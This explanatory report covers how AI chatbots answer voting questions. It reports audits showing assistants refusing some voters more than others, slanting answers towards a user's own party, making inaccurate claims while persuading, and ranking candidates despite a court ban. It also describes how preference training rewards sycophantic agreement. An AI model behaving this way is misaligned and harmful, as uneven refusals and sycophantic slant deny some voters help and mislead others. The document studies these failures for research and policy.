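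An assistant can reply to Carol in roughly five ways. In these samples, candidate A would refund part of high rents, and candidate B would stop taxing overtime pay.

| Step | Sample reply to Carol |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with choosing a candidate." |
| Referral to official sources | "I can't advise on candidates, but your county election board's website shows your ballot and where to vote." |
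| Neutral comparison | "A would refund part of your rent if it is high for your income. B would end tax on overtime. Here is what each plan would cost and who would gain." |
| Conditional match | "If rent matters most and you want the government to help pay it, A is closer to your view. If you would rather keep more of your wages, B is." |
| Outright recommendation | "You should vote for A." |

People who want assistants to give no voting advice would have them stop at the referral. The neutral comparison is the balanced answer, and supporters of matching want the conditional match. An assistant that used everything it knew about Carol could recommend a candidate, because it would fill in her conditions from her history.

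One reply can also combine several steps, such as ruling out a recommendation and offering a conditional match. In September 2026, Adam Johnson of West Virginia reminded ChatGPT that it had once answered a political question with "I can't help you with that." This time, NPR reports, ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but offered to investigate candidates by criteria he chose. Later it gave a hedge that is more useful to a voter than a confident guess, telling him that one Senate candidate had published little about immigration, so it had not assumed that she held the usual Democratic positions.

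### How the wording changes the reply

Claude's answers to Mia Taylor, the liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, covered most of this scale in one sitting. After Claude refused, she asked for progressive groups and strategy, and it linked to voter guides and described each race. She also wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, the Republican running for mayor, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By then Taylor had told Claude her politics and her goal, so her question had become one of tactics rather than of who deserved her vote. If Claude repeated her goal when it named Bass, the advice was a conditional match; otherwise it was a recommendation.

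Chris Johnson, the libertarian in Atlanta, overcame ChatGPT's initial resistance without revealing more about himself. When he asked it to judge the candidates by their voting history, it named Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state. This second request set a standard of evidence, so ChatGPT could treat it as a question of fact.

Chatbots sometimes rank candidates even when the user gives no preferences. Weeks after Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from ranking candidates, the news agency AFP asked several chatbots who the "best candidates for the 2026 elections" would be. The Star reports that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all produced rankings. ChatGPT called Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema the "technically" best options, although Freitas had ruled out running for president. President Lula came between second and fifth, and Flávio Bolsonaro, his main rival in the polls,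 came last or did not appear. Google told AFP that Gemini generates its responses from users' prompts. That is a weak defence, because AFP's prompt contained no preferences on which to base a ranking.

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on 2 November that American chatbots were also naming candidates just before the midterms. The largest record of this comes from Voting Monitor, a project that asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same voter questions almost every day from September. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) describes a test close to Carol's case. On 10 October, the project posed as an undecided voter in Des Moines, Iowa, who cared most about the cost of living, and asked which Senate candidate fit best. ChatGPT and Claude named the Democrat, Josh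 Turek. Gemini named the Republican, Ashley Hinson, and Grok also chose her, answering with only the letter beside her name.

The wording of the question probably explains much of the contrast with the Princeton audit. Carol asks whom she should support. In an example published in Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, the voter asks "which candidate's record and policy positions most closely align with that priority", and the candidates have letters beside their names. A model can treat this as a reading exercise with a correct answer and reply with one letter, but a voter who gets the reply "B" may well take it as advice to vote for B.

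The Iowa voter, like Carol, had named a subject without saying what the government should do about it. Across six Senate races, the four chatbots almost always agreed on the best candidate for someone who cared most about health care or tighter immigration enforcement, but they agreed only about one time in five on the cost of living. Unlike "tighter enforcement," "cost of living" doesn't indicate which way the voter leans, so each model had to assume an opinion, and their assumptions differed. In Texas, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini named the Democrat on 222 of 230 cost-of-living questions, while Grok named the Republican on 79 of 80. A conditional match would have avoided this, because the assistant would have told the voter which opinion led to which candidate.

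In Ohio's actual race, Voting Monitor found that the chatbots' picks favoured the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, by 23 points, when he led the polls by 4.6. That gap is poor evidence of bias, because the picks depend on which issues the project asks about and an even-handed assistant has no reason to name candidates in proportion to their support.

About 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots for election information, and four in ten of those users wanted suggestions on how to vote, according to Alaska News. So about 3% of adults were asking for something like the last two steps of the scale.

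### The 2024 campaign

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study, examined how an earlier generation of models handled such questions during the presidential campaign. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways. Some versions stated the user's party or ethnic group, and others added an instruction, such as asking the model to explain its reasoning.

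When asked which candidate best fitted words such as "trustworthy" or "divisive", OpenAI's GPT models refused most often, Google's Gemini models least often, and Anthropic's Claude models fell in between. When the user stated a party or ethnic group, Gemini's answers changed most and GPT's least, with Claude's again in between. These two results may be connected, because a stock refusal is the same for every user, so a model that refuses often can look even-handed simply because it rarely answers.

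Models that refused a question sometimes implied an answer to it when they responded to related questions. Many would not predict the election winner, so Cen and colleagues asked them how various groups of voters would answer exit-poll questions and calculated the vote shares those answers implied. Suppose a model says that 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 44% of all voters would name the economy as their main concern. If w is Harris's share of the two-candidate vote, then 60w + 20(1 − w) = 44, so w is 0.6, which implies a Harris win. The implied winner changed with the exit-poll question, so these forecasts weren't very reliable.

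The assistants' behaviour also changed during the campaign, sometimes gradually and sometimes overnight. Cen and colleagues could match some of the sudden changes to announced model updates, but others had no known cause. The changes were often mild, though they persisted across questions. The researchers converted answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how much those numbers changed. This method detects any change in content, so a shift could mean more refusals, fewer refusals or a different way of answering.

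These results are out of date, because the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all came out before July 2024. Later tests don't show a steady trend towards more refusal or less. In an audit of voting advice that covered several generations of models, GPT-4o refused 38% of the time and the newer GPT-5.2 refused 67%. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 67% and Gemini 3 Flash 92%. Google's models had gone from the most likely to answer in 2024 to the most likely to refuse, though on a different kind of question. But by autumn 2026, Gemini was naming Senate candidates for Voting Monitor.

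### Voters who fit a party and voters who don't

That audit is the AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users*. The political scientist Jan Zilinsky gave twelve models six short user self-descriptions, each followed by a question about whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican. Zilinsky asked each question ten times with the parties in each order, which gave 240 answers per description.

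| What the voter says | Recommendations for the matching party, out of 240 | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Socially and economically liberal | 226 | 6% |
| Socially and economically conservative | 213 | 11% |
| Typically agrees with Democrats | 105 | 56% |
| Typically agrees with Republicans | 87 | 64% |
| Agrees with Democrats but dislikes their methods | 30 | 88% |
| Agrees with Republicans but dislikes their methods | 39 | 84% |

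All 700 recommendations matched the side the voter had given, though it takes little political knowledge to point a liberal towards the Democrats. The refusals are more interesting, but Zilinsky's system prompt inflated their number by allowing only three replies: "Democrat", "Republican" or "I cannot assist you." A model that would normally have compared the parties, or asked the voter what bothered them about the Democrats' methods, had to name a party or refuse.

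Overall, the models refused Republican-leaning voters 53% of the time and Democratic-leaning voters 50%. Individual models showed larger differences, which partly cancelled out. Mistral Large 3 gave a recommendation in 62% of its answers to Democratic-leaning voters and 33% of those to Republican-leaning voters. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave Republican-leaning voters more recommendations, in 83% of answers compared with 67% for Democratic-leaning voters. GPT-5.2 treated the two groups identically, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated them almost identically. Gemini 3 Flash made only ten recommendations, all to Democratic-leaning voters. But Zilinsky had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so those ten could come from one prompt repeated ten times. For the same reason, the gap between 6% and 11% in the table's first two rows could come from one model's response to one wording.

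When a user states a clear side, a model's recommendation mostly follows it and reveals little about the model's own lean. In *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models* (2026), Zilinsky therefore also tested how models respond to voters without a clear side. Cross-pressured voters, who could support either party, made statements such as "I am economically conservative, but socially liberal." The models recommended the Democrats to them in 42% of cases and the Republicans in 34%. For voters who agreed with neither party or felt politically homeless, the figures were 27.9% and 15.1%. Of the eight models with a statistically significant lean with these voters, six favored the Democrats, while xAI's and DeepSeek's favored the Republicans.

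The models named a party for politically homeless voters in 43% of cases, although these voters had given them nothing to match and the models could have refused. People with a firm party loyalty already know how they will probably vote. The models' lean appears in their answers to undecided people, who have the most use for advice and are least able to notice that it comes from something other than their own views.

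Zilinsky also tested voters who gave only a concern, such as crime, high taxes, accessible health care or school shootings. When the models answered, they tended to name the party that the public associates with the issue, an association political scientists call issue ownership. This may be why Voting Monitor's chatbots agreed about health care. Matching voters to parties this way is crude, because someone can worry about crime and also want shorter prison sentences.

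### Who gets refused

An assistant may also refuse a user because of a personal detail with no obvious connection to politics. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) tested this by having users introduce themselves as fans of different American football teams before making requests that ChatGPT might decline. ChatGPT refused Los Angeles Chargers fans most often. It refused them 5% more often than it refused Philadelphia Eagles fans on requests for censored information, 7% more often on right-leaning political requests and 10% more often on left-leaning ones. It treated Dallas Cowboys fans, who are among the most conservative in the league, much like users who had said they were conservative.

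The Cowboys result suggests that ChatGPT inferred users' politics from a hobby and that this affected which requests it refused. The Chargers result doesn't fit that explanation, since ChatGPT refused those fans more often on requests from both political sides. That result may reflect a stray association with the team's name or city. The model is more than two years old, but a union contract or a church reading is a much stronger political hint than a favourite team.

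Later studies used different topics, set-ups and definitions of refusal, so their results can seem to contradict this. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that political refusals were rare across thirteen models, and that there were none when users stated only an opinion. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found that five of six systems refused at least three-quarters of the time on abortion. But Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it describes both sides without taking one, which is a neutral comparison on Carol's scale. Someone who supports the balanced answer would call many of those refusals good answers. Timoneda's figures are best read as showing who gets the assistant's own view, not who gets help.

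Timoneda's experiment is still the most careful test of whether that depends on the user. It used 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user chatted about a subject, gradually revealed a view, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for an answer. The scripts were identical except for the user's views. On abortion, the question was "So should abortion be legal?"

GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers, while Gemma 4, an open model from Google, never took one. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 48 of its 139 answers (35%) to strongly conservative users, but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. By contrast, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives more often than liberals. Across the full range of users, the gap was roughly 12 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek and 24 for Mistral. Grok 4.3 refused liberals and conservatives about equally often.

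Some of the positions Claude took with conservatives were liberal, so it was not simply agreeing with them. It may have taken positions with these users because they argued for near-total abortion bans. In its last reply before the direct question, Claude always raised exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy, and it is hard to defend an exception without taking a position. The imbalance did not extend to every contested subject. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96% of the time, whatever the user thought.

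Gemma's pattern on climate change is harder to excuse, because it gave the facts less often to the people most likely to be wrong about them. Gemma stated the scientific consensus in nearly all its answers to people who accepted it, but took a position in only 52–58% of its answers to sceptics.

Nobody has run this experiment with candidates instead of issues, or with the user's politics stored in memory instead of stated in the conversation. Timoneda tested the commercial models through the API, so the apps might behave differently. Still, the results show that which users get fewer answers depends on the model and the subject and can change with an update, so it isn't always the same side. When users pressed Grok 3 a second time in February 2026, it mostly gave positions to liberals. By July, Grok 4.3 was answering moderate conservatives more readily under the same pressure.

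### Why uneven refusal is a bias

Suppose 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives ask an assistant to compare the candidates for state treasurer, a race that many voters leave blank. The assistant gives the same fair comparison to 900 of the liberals and 500 of the conservatives, and refuses the rest. Suppose also that one in ten of the people who read it vote in the race when they would otherwise have skipped it, and that each picks their own side's candidate. The liberals' candidate then gains 90 votes and the conservatives' candidate gains 50, so the uneven refusals shift the margin by 40 votes even though the comparison is fair.

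Even if no votes changed, one group would have received free research help that the other did not get. The same reasoning applies when refusals depend on the candidate instead of the user, as Meta AI's did in Brazil.

This kind of bias is unusually hard to notice. People can criticise the text of a slanted answer, but a refused user sees only a polite refusal and, as Timoneda points out, can't know that someone else got an answer. Common ways of scoring political bias also miss it, because many researchers put a refusal at the midpoint of their scale, as if it were a moderate opinion. Scored this way, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 averaged 5.1 and 4.7 out of 10 on abortion. Both scores look centrist, even though the newer version had stopped agreeing with liberals and still agreed with conservatives.

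Not every difference in refusal rates is unfair. A voter who agrees with the Democrats but dislikes their methods is harder to advise than a committed liberal, so an assistant has good reason to withhold a recommendation. The fair comparison is with a voter who agrees with the Republicans but dislikes their methods. In Zilinsky's audit, the refusal rate was 88% for the first voter and 84% for the second, which is close to equal treatment.

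A company could make its assistant refuse everyone equally, but people who know how to reword a question would still get more help than those who don't. An assistant can narrow that gap by saying what it will do instead when it declines to recommend a candidate, as ChatGPT did for Adam Johnson. Carol and a voter with the opposite politics would then both learn from the first reply that the assistant can compare the candidates on rent or match them to a candidate based on what they want done about it.

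## How much an assistant's answer changes knowledge and votes

When an assistant refuses to answer a voter's question, the voter misses whatever they would have learned, and a slanted answer may push them towards one candidate. How much either matters depends on how much a chatbot changes what people know and how they vote. Researchers have run large experiments on this since 2024, but the best-known ones tested chatbots that were told to change people's minds, and ChatGPT has no such instructions when Carol asks about the Senate.

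A chatbot talking to an Ohio renter about that race might have instructions to win votes for a particular candidate, or it might explain where both candidates stand, or tell the renter whom to choose. Voters respond quite differently to persuasion, information and recommendations, yet people often quote results about persuasion as if they applied to all three.

### Chatbots that inform

Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and colleagues built a chatbot version of a voting advice application. Users told it which issues mattered to them, and it explained where the parties stood, drawing its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. According to Macdonald (2026), nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation took part in three experiments. The largest had 2,000 participants and took place shortly before the 2024 American election.

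Participants' knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and about 4 points on other issues. Their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. An earlier version of the paper, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), also reports weaker effects on votes and on how people rated the parties.

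Sevi suspects that American politics is so polarised that young people didn't want to join either side, even once they knew more about both. But the average can also stay the same when people change their minds in opposite directions, for example if ten move towards the Democrats because of health care and ten towards the Republicans because of taxes. To detect this, researchers have to check whether each person moved towards the party closest to their own views.

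Other chatbots designed to inform voters have had similarly small effects on votes. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) tested one that answered questions about ballot initiatives and found no clear effect on how people voted or whether they said they had voted. The chatbot made further information seem easier to get for people who had known little beforehand, but only if the researchers told them how well they had done with the bot at first. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas around the 2024 election. Those who used the chatbot reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters.

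The gain in knowledge also depends on what people would have used instead. *In pursuit of informed voters* compared ordinary Dutch voting advice applications with versions with a built-in chatbot. In the first study, of 93 students during the 2023 election, those with the chatbot felt better informed but knew no more facts than the others. A second study, of 144 participants, produced largely the same results.

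So if an assistant refuses to compare the candidates, someone like Carol may end up knowing a good deal less, unless she finds a decent comparison elsewhere. It is less clear whether refusals also keep people from voting, since the voter guide raised intentions to vote but BallotBot had no clear effect on reported turnout.

### Chatbots told to persuade

About two months before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues asked more than 2,300 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted one of the two and had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study in Nature, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the average shift at around 2 to 3 points. They compare this with political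 advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

People who initially opposed a chatbot's candidate moved most. When the conversation was about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, Science in Poland reports. Lin and colleagues found larger shifts when they repeated the experiment before elections in Canada and Poland. The largest shifts, in double digits, were among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

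The Massachusetts result suggests that people change their views more when they have thought less about the choice. Nearly every American already had an opinion of Trump. A race for state treasurer is probably more like the ballot measure, and voters are also likely to want help with it.

Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on this scale still prefers the same candidate, so a shift in points does not necessarily change a vote. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and people don't ask ChatGPT an ordinary question with that expectation.

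For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations with adults in the UK. The average set-up moved people's opinions 9.4 points compared with a control group. That is much more than in the presidential experiment, probably because people hold opinions on a single policy less firmly than opinions of a famous candidate.

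The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to appeal to the user's moral values was less effective than the plain instruction. Across instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. In the presidential experiment, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones.

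*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), supports the explanation based on the number of claims. AI persuaded people 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and stood to win bonuses. But when the researchers made the AI write at a human's length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

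These findings also matter for balanced answers. If Carol reads ten facts that favour one candidate and six that favour the other, the difference in number may move her even if every fact is true. At 0.3 points per claim, the four extra facts would produce a shift of 1.2 points. This is only a rough guess, because the experiments tested one-sided arguments, not comparisons.

This could happen to Carol without a long conversation. In the 2025 study, a single 200-word persuasive message moved people about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them about 10.

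### How long the effects last

About a third of the shift in the presidential experiment was still there more than a month later. In the 2025 study of policy issues, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

The 2026 follow-up came later, five to ten months after the conversations. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An argument that Carol read in the spring would therefore matter little in November. But she is asking a week before she votes, so most of the effect may remain on election day.

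Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether persuasion changes what people do. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants faced a new choice about donating four and a half months later. The experiment measured behaviour rather than opinion, though giving away pennies in a study is easier than changing a vote.

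### What personal information adds

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using information about a person to make a chatbot more persuasive. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. They also trained models on conversations that came with details such as each person's age, ideology and party. In the third, a separate model used all this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

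Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and none of the three methods added more than 1 point. The instruction to use facts added 2.3 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that AI messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Some researchers consider tailoring more effective. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* says most scholars agree that tailoring is persuasive, though much of that literature is older than chatbots. The presidential experiment can't help settle this, because every chatbot in it received the participant's initial preference, so there was no version without that information to compare.

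These tests may understate the gain from memory for two reasons. People in the impersonal conversations could still tell the chatbot what they thought, so it could adapt to them anyway. And a short list of personal details is much less than ChatGPT has after a year of helping Carol with chores. Even so, the results suggest that giving Democrats and Republicans different facts is a larger danger of memory than cleverly tailoring arguments, since people seem to be moved by facts.

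### Ordinary conversations about politics

Most assistants aren't trying to persuade anyone, but they may still lean to one side. The two most relevant experiments had conflicting results on whether such a lean affects users.

For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues recruited 935 registered voters while Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee. Of these, 695 had five exchanges about Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade, but all three leaned towards Biden. Afterwards, 24% of the neutral participants had shifted towards Biden, and nearly 20% of Trump's supporters supported him less strongly. Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, which is equivalent to about two people in every hundred switching from Trump to Biden, about four neutral people in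 every hundred choosing Biden, or a mix of the two.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model. People moved 3.5 points towards the model's position on average, but this shift came from the conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Those conversations moved people over 10 points more than the others did. When the models had no such instruction, the researchers found no effect, and they could rule out even the smallest shift that they had decided in advance would matter.

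Both results could be right if the slant in the first study was much stronger. In separate tests, Potter and colleagues found that models wrote more about the benefits of Biden's policies than about those of Trump's, and refused more often to discuss the drawbacks of Biden's. The first study was also about candidates, while the second was about issues. The second result is more encouraging for an assistant that gives roughly balanced answers, but a company can't assume its assistant is that balanced without checking.

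Users may resist a slant that they notice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. But people are probably slowest to notice a slant towards their own party.

### Recommendations

Carol asked for a recommendation, and the evidence on how recommendations affect votes comes mainly from voting advice applications. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues ran two experiments during the UK's 2024 general election, one with a survey panel and the other inside a working application. Using the application gave voters a lasting sense of how close they were to each party on the issues. It also shifted their party preferences toward the advice and affected how they voted.

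Earlier studies had similar results. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with more than 70,000 users in nine countries, which found that voting advice applications significantly affected turnout and vote choice but increased knowledge only modestly. A study of the 2006 Dutch election found that they had a substantial effect on party choice, especially among undecided voters.

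This is almost the opposite of the result with Sevi's chatbot, which taught people a lot but hardly changed their preferences. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but telling voters which party is closest to their views may well affect their vote more than describing all the parties. That makes accurate matching more important, because a good match helps voters act on their views, while a bad one can lead them to vote for a party that doesn't share them.

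It is less clear how people respond when an assistant makes the recommendation. They might trust it more than a website because it gives reasons and answers objections, or less because they can't see how it reached its result. When Atkinson and Saproza predicted gains for German voters, they assumed that everyone would follow Gemini's advice. The Algorithms+Elections Project has not reported whether ChatGPT's answers changed any votes.

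### A small slant in a close race

A rough calculation shows how much a slant could matter. It needs five assumptions.

- A million people vote in a Senate race with two candidates.
- Of these, 5%, or 50,000, ask an assistant about the race in the last few days, so the effect has no time to fade.
- All the answers slant towards the same candidate by the same amount.
- A completely one-sided answer, which the Princeton judges would rate 3, moves the reader 3 points, as in the Harris and Trump experiment. A weaker slant moves them in proportion.
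- Each point of movement makes one reader in a hundred switch candidates.

If every answer were completely one-sided, 1,500 of the 50,000 people would switch candidates. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 3,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. Memory shifted answers towards users' own parties by only about 0.08 points on the judges' scale. If a slant that small favoured the same candidate in every answer, 40 people would switch and the margin would change by 80 votes.

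| Slant of every answer, from 0 to 3 | Change in margin if 5% of voters ask | Change in margin if 40% ask |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (completely one-sided) | 3,000 votes | 24,000 votes |
| 1 | 1,000 votes | 8,000 votes |
| 0.08 (the size of the shift from memory) | 80 votes | 640 votes |

The 40% column uses the highest estimate of how many American adults get election information from AI. It probably overstates the effect, because many of those people only wanted practical details, such as where to vote.

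The last assumption probably makes the effect look too large as well, since most people's preferences are far from the point where a small push would change their vote. The fourth could make it look too small, because readers may move more than 3 points in a race they know little about, as they did on the Massachusetts ballot measure. If people ask a month before the election instead of in the last few days, about a third of the effect would remain.

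A slant as large as the one from memory would therefore decide only an extremely close race. A slant of 1 point in every answer, perhaps after a faulty model update, could decide a race with a margin of a tenth of a percentage point. The third assumption, which matters most, fits an error that all users share, like the Japanese recommendations for the Communists, but not the slant from memory.

### When the slant follows the user's own party

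Suppose that half of the 50,000 people who ask are Democrats and half are Republicans, and that the assistant's memory of each user slants its answer towards that user's party. Most of them were going to vote for their party anyway, so the slant can only help the party by keeping the others from leaving it.

Suppose that after reading a balanced answer, 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans would vote for the other side's candidate, perhaps because that candidate had the better plan for rents. If the slant works as in the calculation, it would keep about 20 people in each group from switching. Neither candidate's total would change, so nobody could tell from the election result that about 40 people had voted differently than they would have with balanced information.

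The effects on the two groups cancel out only if the groups are about equal in size. If Democrats made up 60% of those who asked, the slant would keep 24 Democrats and 16 Republicans from voting for the other party's candidate, and the Democratic candidate's margin would improve by 16 votes. In Caucus AI's poll, supporters of the two parties were almost equally likely to plan on using a chatbot, so a large imbalance seems unlikely for now.

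It is uncertain how strongly people respond to a slant towards their own side. In the presidential experiment, chatbots changed opponents' views more than supporters', partly because someone who already rates a candidate at 95 can't go much higher. But Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when a model argued against their own party, which suggests they accept arguments for their own side more easily.

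If most of the average shift comes from a few users like the Michigan Democrat in the Princeton audit, the assistant is reinforcing the views of people who have already told it their politics and hardly affecting anyone else. Those users may also ask about politics often, and memory slanted the assistant's answers about the news more than its answers about voting. The persuasion experiments tested only one or a few conversations, so they can't show how a year of news summaries that slightly favor a user's side would affect that user's willingness to consider the other candidate.

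## How training can aim at these norms

If an assistant slants its answers towards each user's own party, the election result may not show it. A company therefore has to decide in advance which parts of an answer are allowed to depend on who is asking, and train the assistant accordingly.

### What should stay the same when the user changes

Each of the four views gives a developer a different target.

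| View | What must stay the same for every user | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| No voting advice | Declining to name a candidate | The election office the assistant refers them to |
| Same balanced answer | The facts about each candidate, their emphasis, and the willingness to give them | The race, the language, the length and the issue the voter asks about |
| Matching | The facts, the willingness to answer, and the candidate named for a given set of stated priorities | The candidate named, if a stated priority changes |
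| Using everything | The facts, and the method for working out how a policy affects someone | The issues raised and the candidate named |

The matching view gives the most useful target for training. If two voters ask the same question and state the same priorities, a difference in party, religion or job should not change the facts they are given, whether the assistant answers, or which candidate it recommends. A difference in stated priorities may change the recommendation. Supporters of the first two views could also accept this target, since an assistant that never recommends anyone can't recommend different candidates to different people.

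Suppose Carol adds that she wants the government to limit rent increases. ChatGPT should name the same candidate even if its memory contained a small-business licence instead of her union contract and didn't mention a church reading. If she wanted faster building permits instead, it might name the other candidate. Because answers also vary by chance, the target is how often the assistant names each candidate. If it names the first candidate to 30% of churchgoers with Carol's priorities, it should name that candidate to about 30% of atheists with the same priorities.

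Mentioning a job or a party doesn't make it a priority unless the voter says how it matters to their vote. A voter who says "I'm a nurse, and hospital staffing matters most to me" gives the assistant an issue to compare the candidates on. Likewise, a Republican who says they want their party to control the Senate has stated a priority that settles most Senate races.

OpenAI accepts part of this target. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* says users can adjust ChatGPT's tone and instructions, but "these controls don't change the facts".

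### How training on preferences rewards agreement

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by training it on human preferences:

1. People compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts those choices.
3. The developer trains the assistant to write answers that get high scores.

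*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this process makes a model agree with users more. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer ones that side with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the last step exaggerates that preference.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the assistant. Suppose a Republican asks about a tax plan, and 60% of the time raters prefer an answer that takes the user's side to an equally good one that doesn't. In the standard formula for learning from comparisons, the difference in reward between the two answers is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(0.41β), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If all agreeing answers get the same reward,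 a model that used to agree half the time will agree 60% of the time when β is 1 and 84% of the time when β is 4.

Recruiting equal numbers of Democratic and Republican raters wouldn't necessarily prevent political sycophancy, in which the assistant sides with whoever is asking. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters on both sides of an issue can favour answers that agree with them. The assistant then learns to agree with both sides, even from perfectly balanced data.

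Raters may choose the agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, a company should be careful with thumbs-up ratings from its app, since users are rating answers to their own questions.

To measure how often reward models favor agreement over accuracy, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common. On the rest, it made agreement rarer, so preference training can also teach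 a model to correct people. The experiment didn't cover politics, but the problem could be worse there, because a question about whom to vote for has no correct answer that a reward model could score above agreement.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing the model's agreement with false beliefs. That would still leave whatever agreement the model started with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured such agreement in 13 versions of small open models, some from before assistant training and some from after. Even the earliest versions moved towards an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and moved further if that person was a professor. When the user objected to an answer they had already given, the earliest versions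 mostly kept it, but all the later versions abandoned it more often.

This matters for memory because ChatGPT's notes about Carol reach the model as text alongside her question, much like the suggestions in the prompt. Better preference data might stop ChatGPT from backing down in an argument about rent control, but not from relying on her union contract. The study used multiple-choice questions with correct answers, so this is only a plausible guess about voting advice.

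### Written principles and system prompts

A company can reduce its dependence on raters' tastes by writing down how the assistant should behave and rewarding answers that fit. Anthropic calls its version character training. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has trained Claude since early 2024 on traits such as avoiding strong partisan stances and answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

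These traits describe Claude's own politics rather than how it responds to the user's. An assistant that leaned left for liberals and right for conservatives might look neutral on average. Another trait is that Claude doesn't think it's its place to push people to challenge their perspectives. That is reasonable for an assistant used by millions, but it could become an excuse for never mentioning a weakness in the user's favourite candidate. The same trait includes a commitment to objective data, which a voting assistant would need to take at least as seriously as the rule against pushing people.

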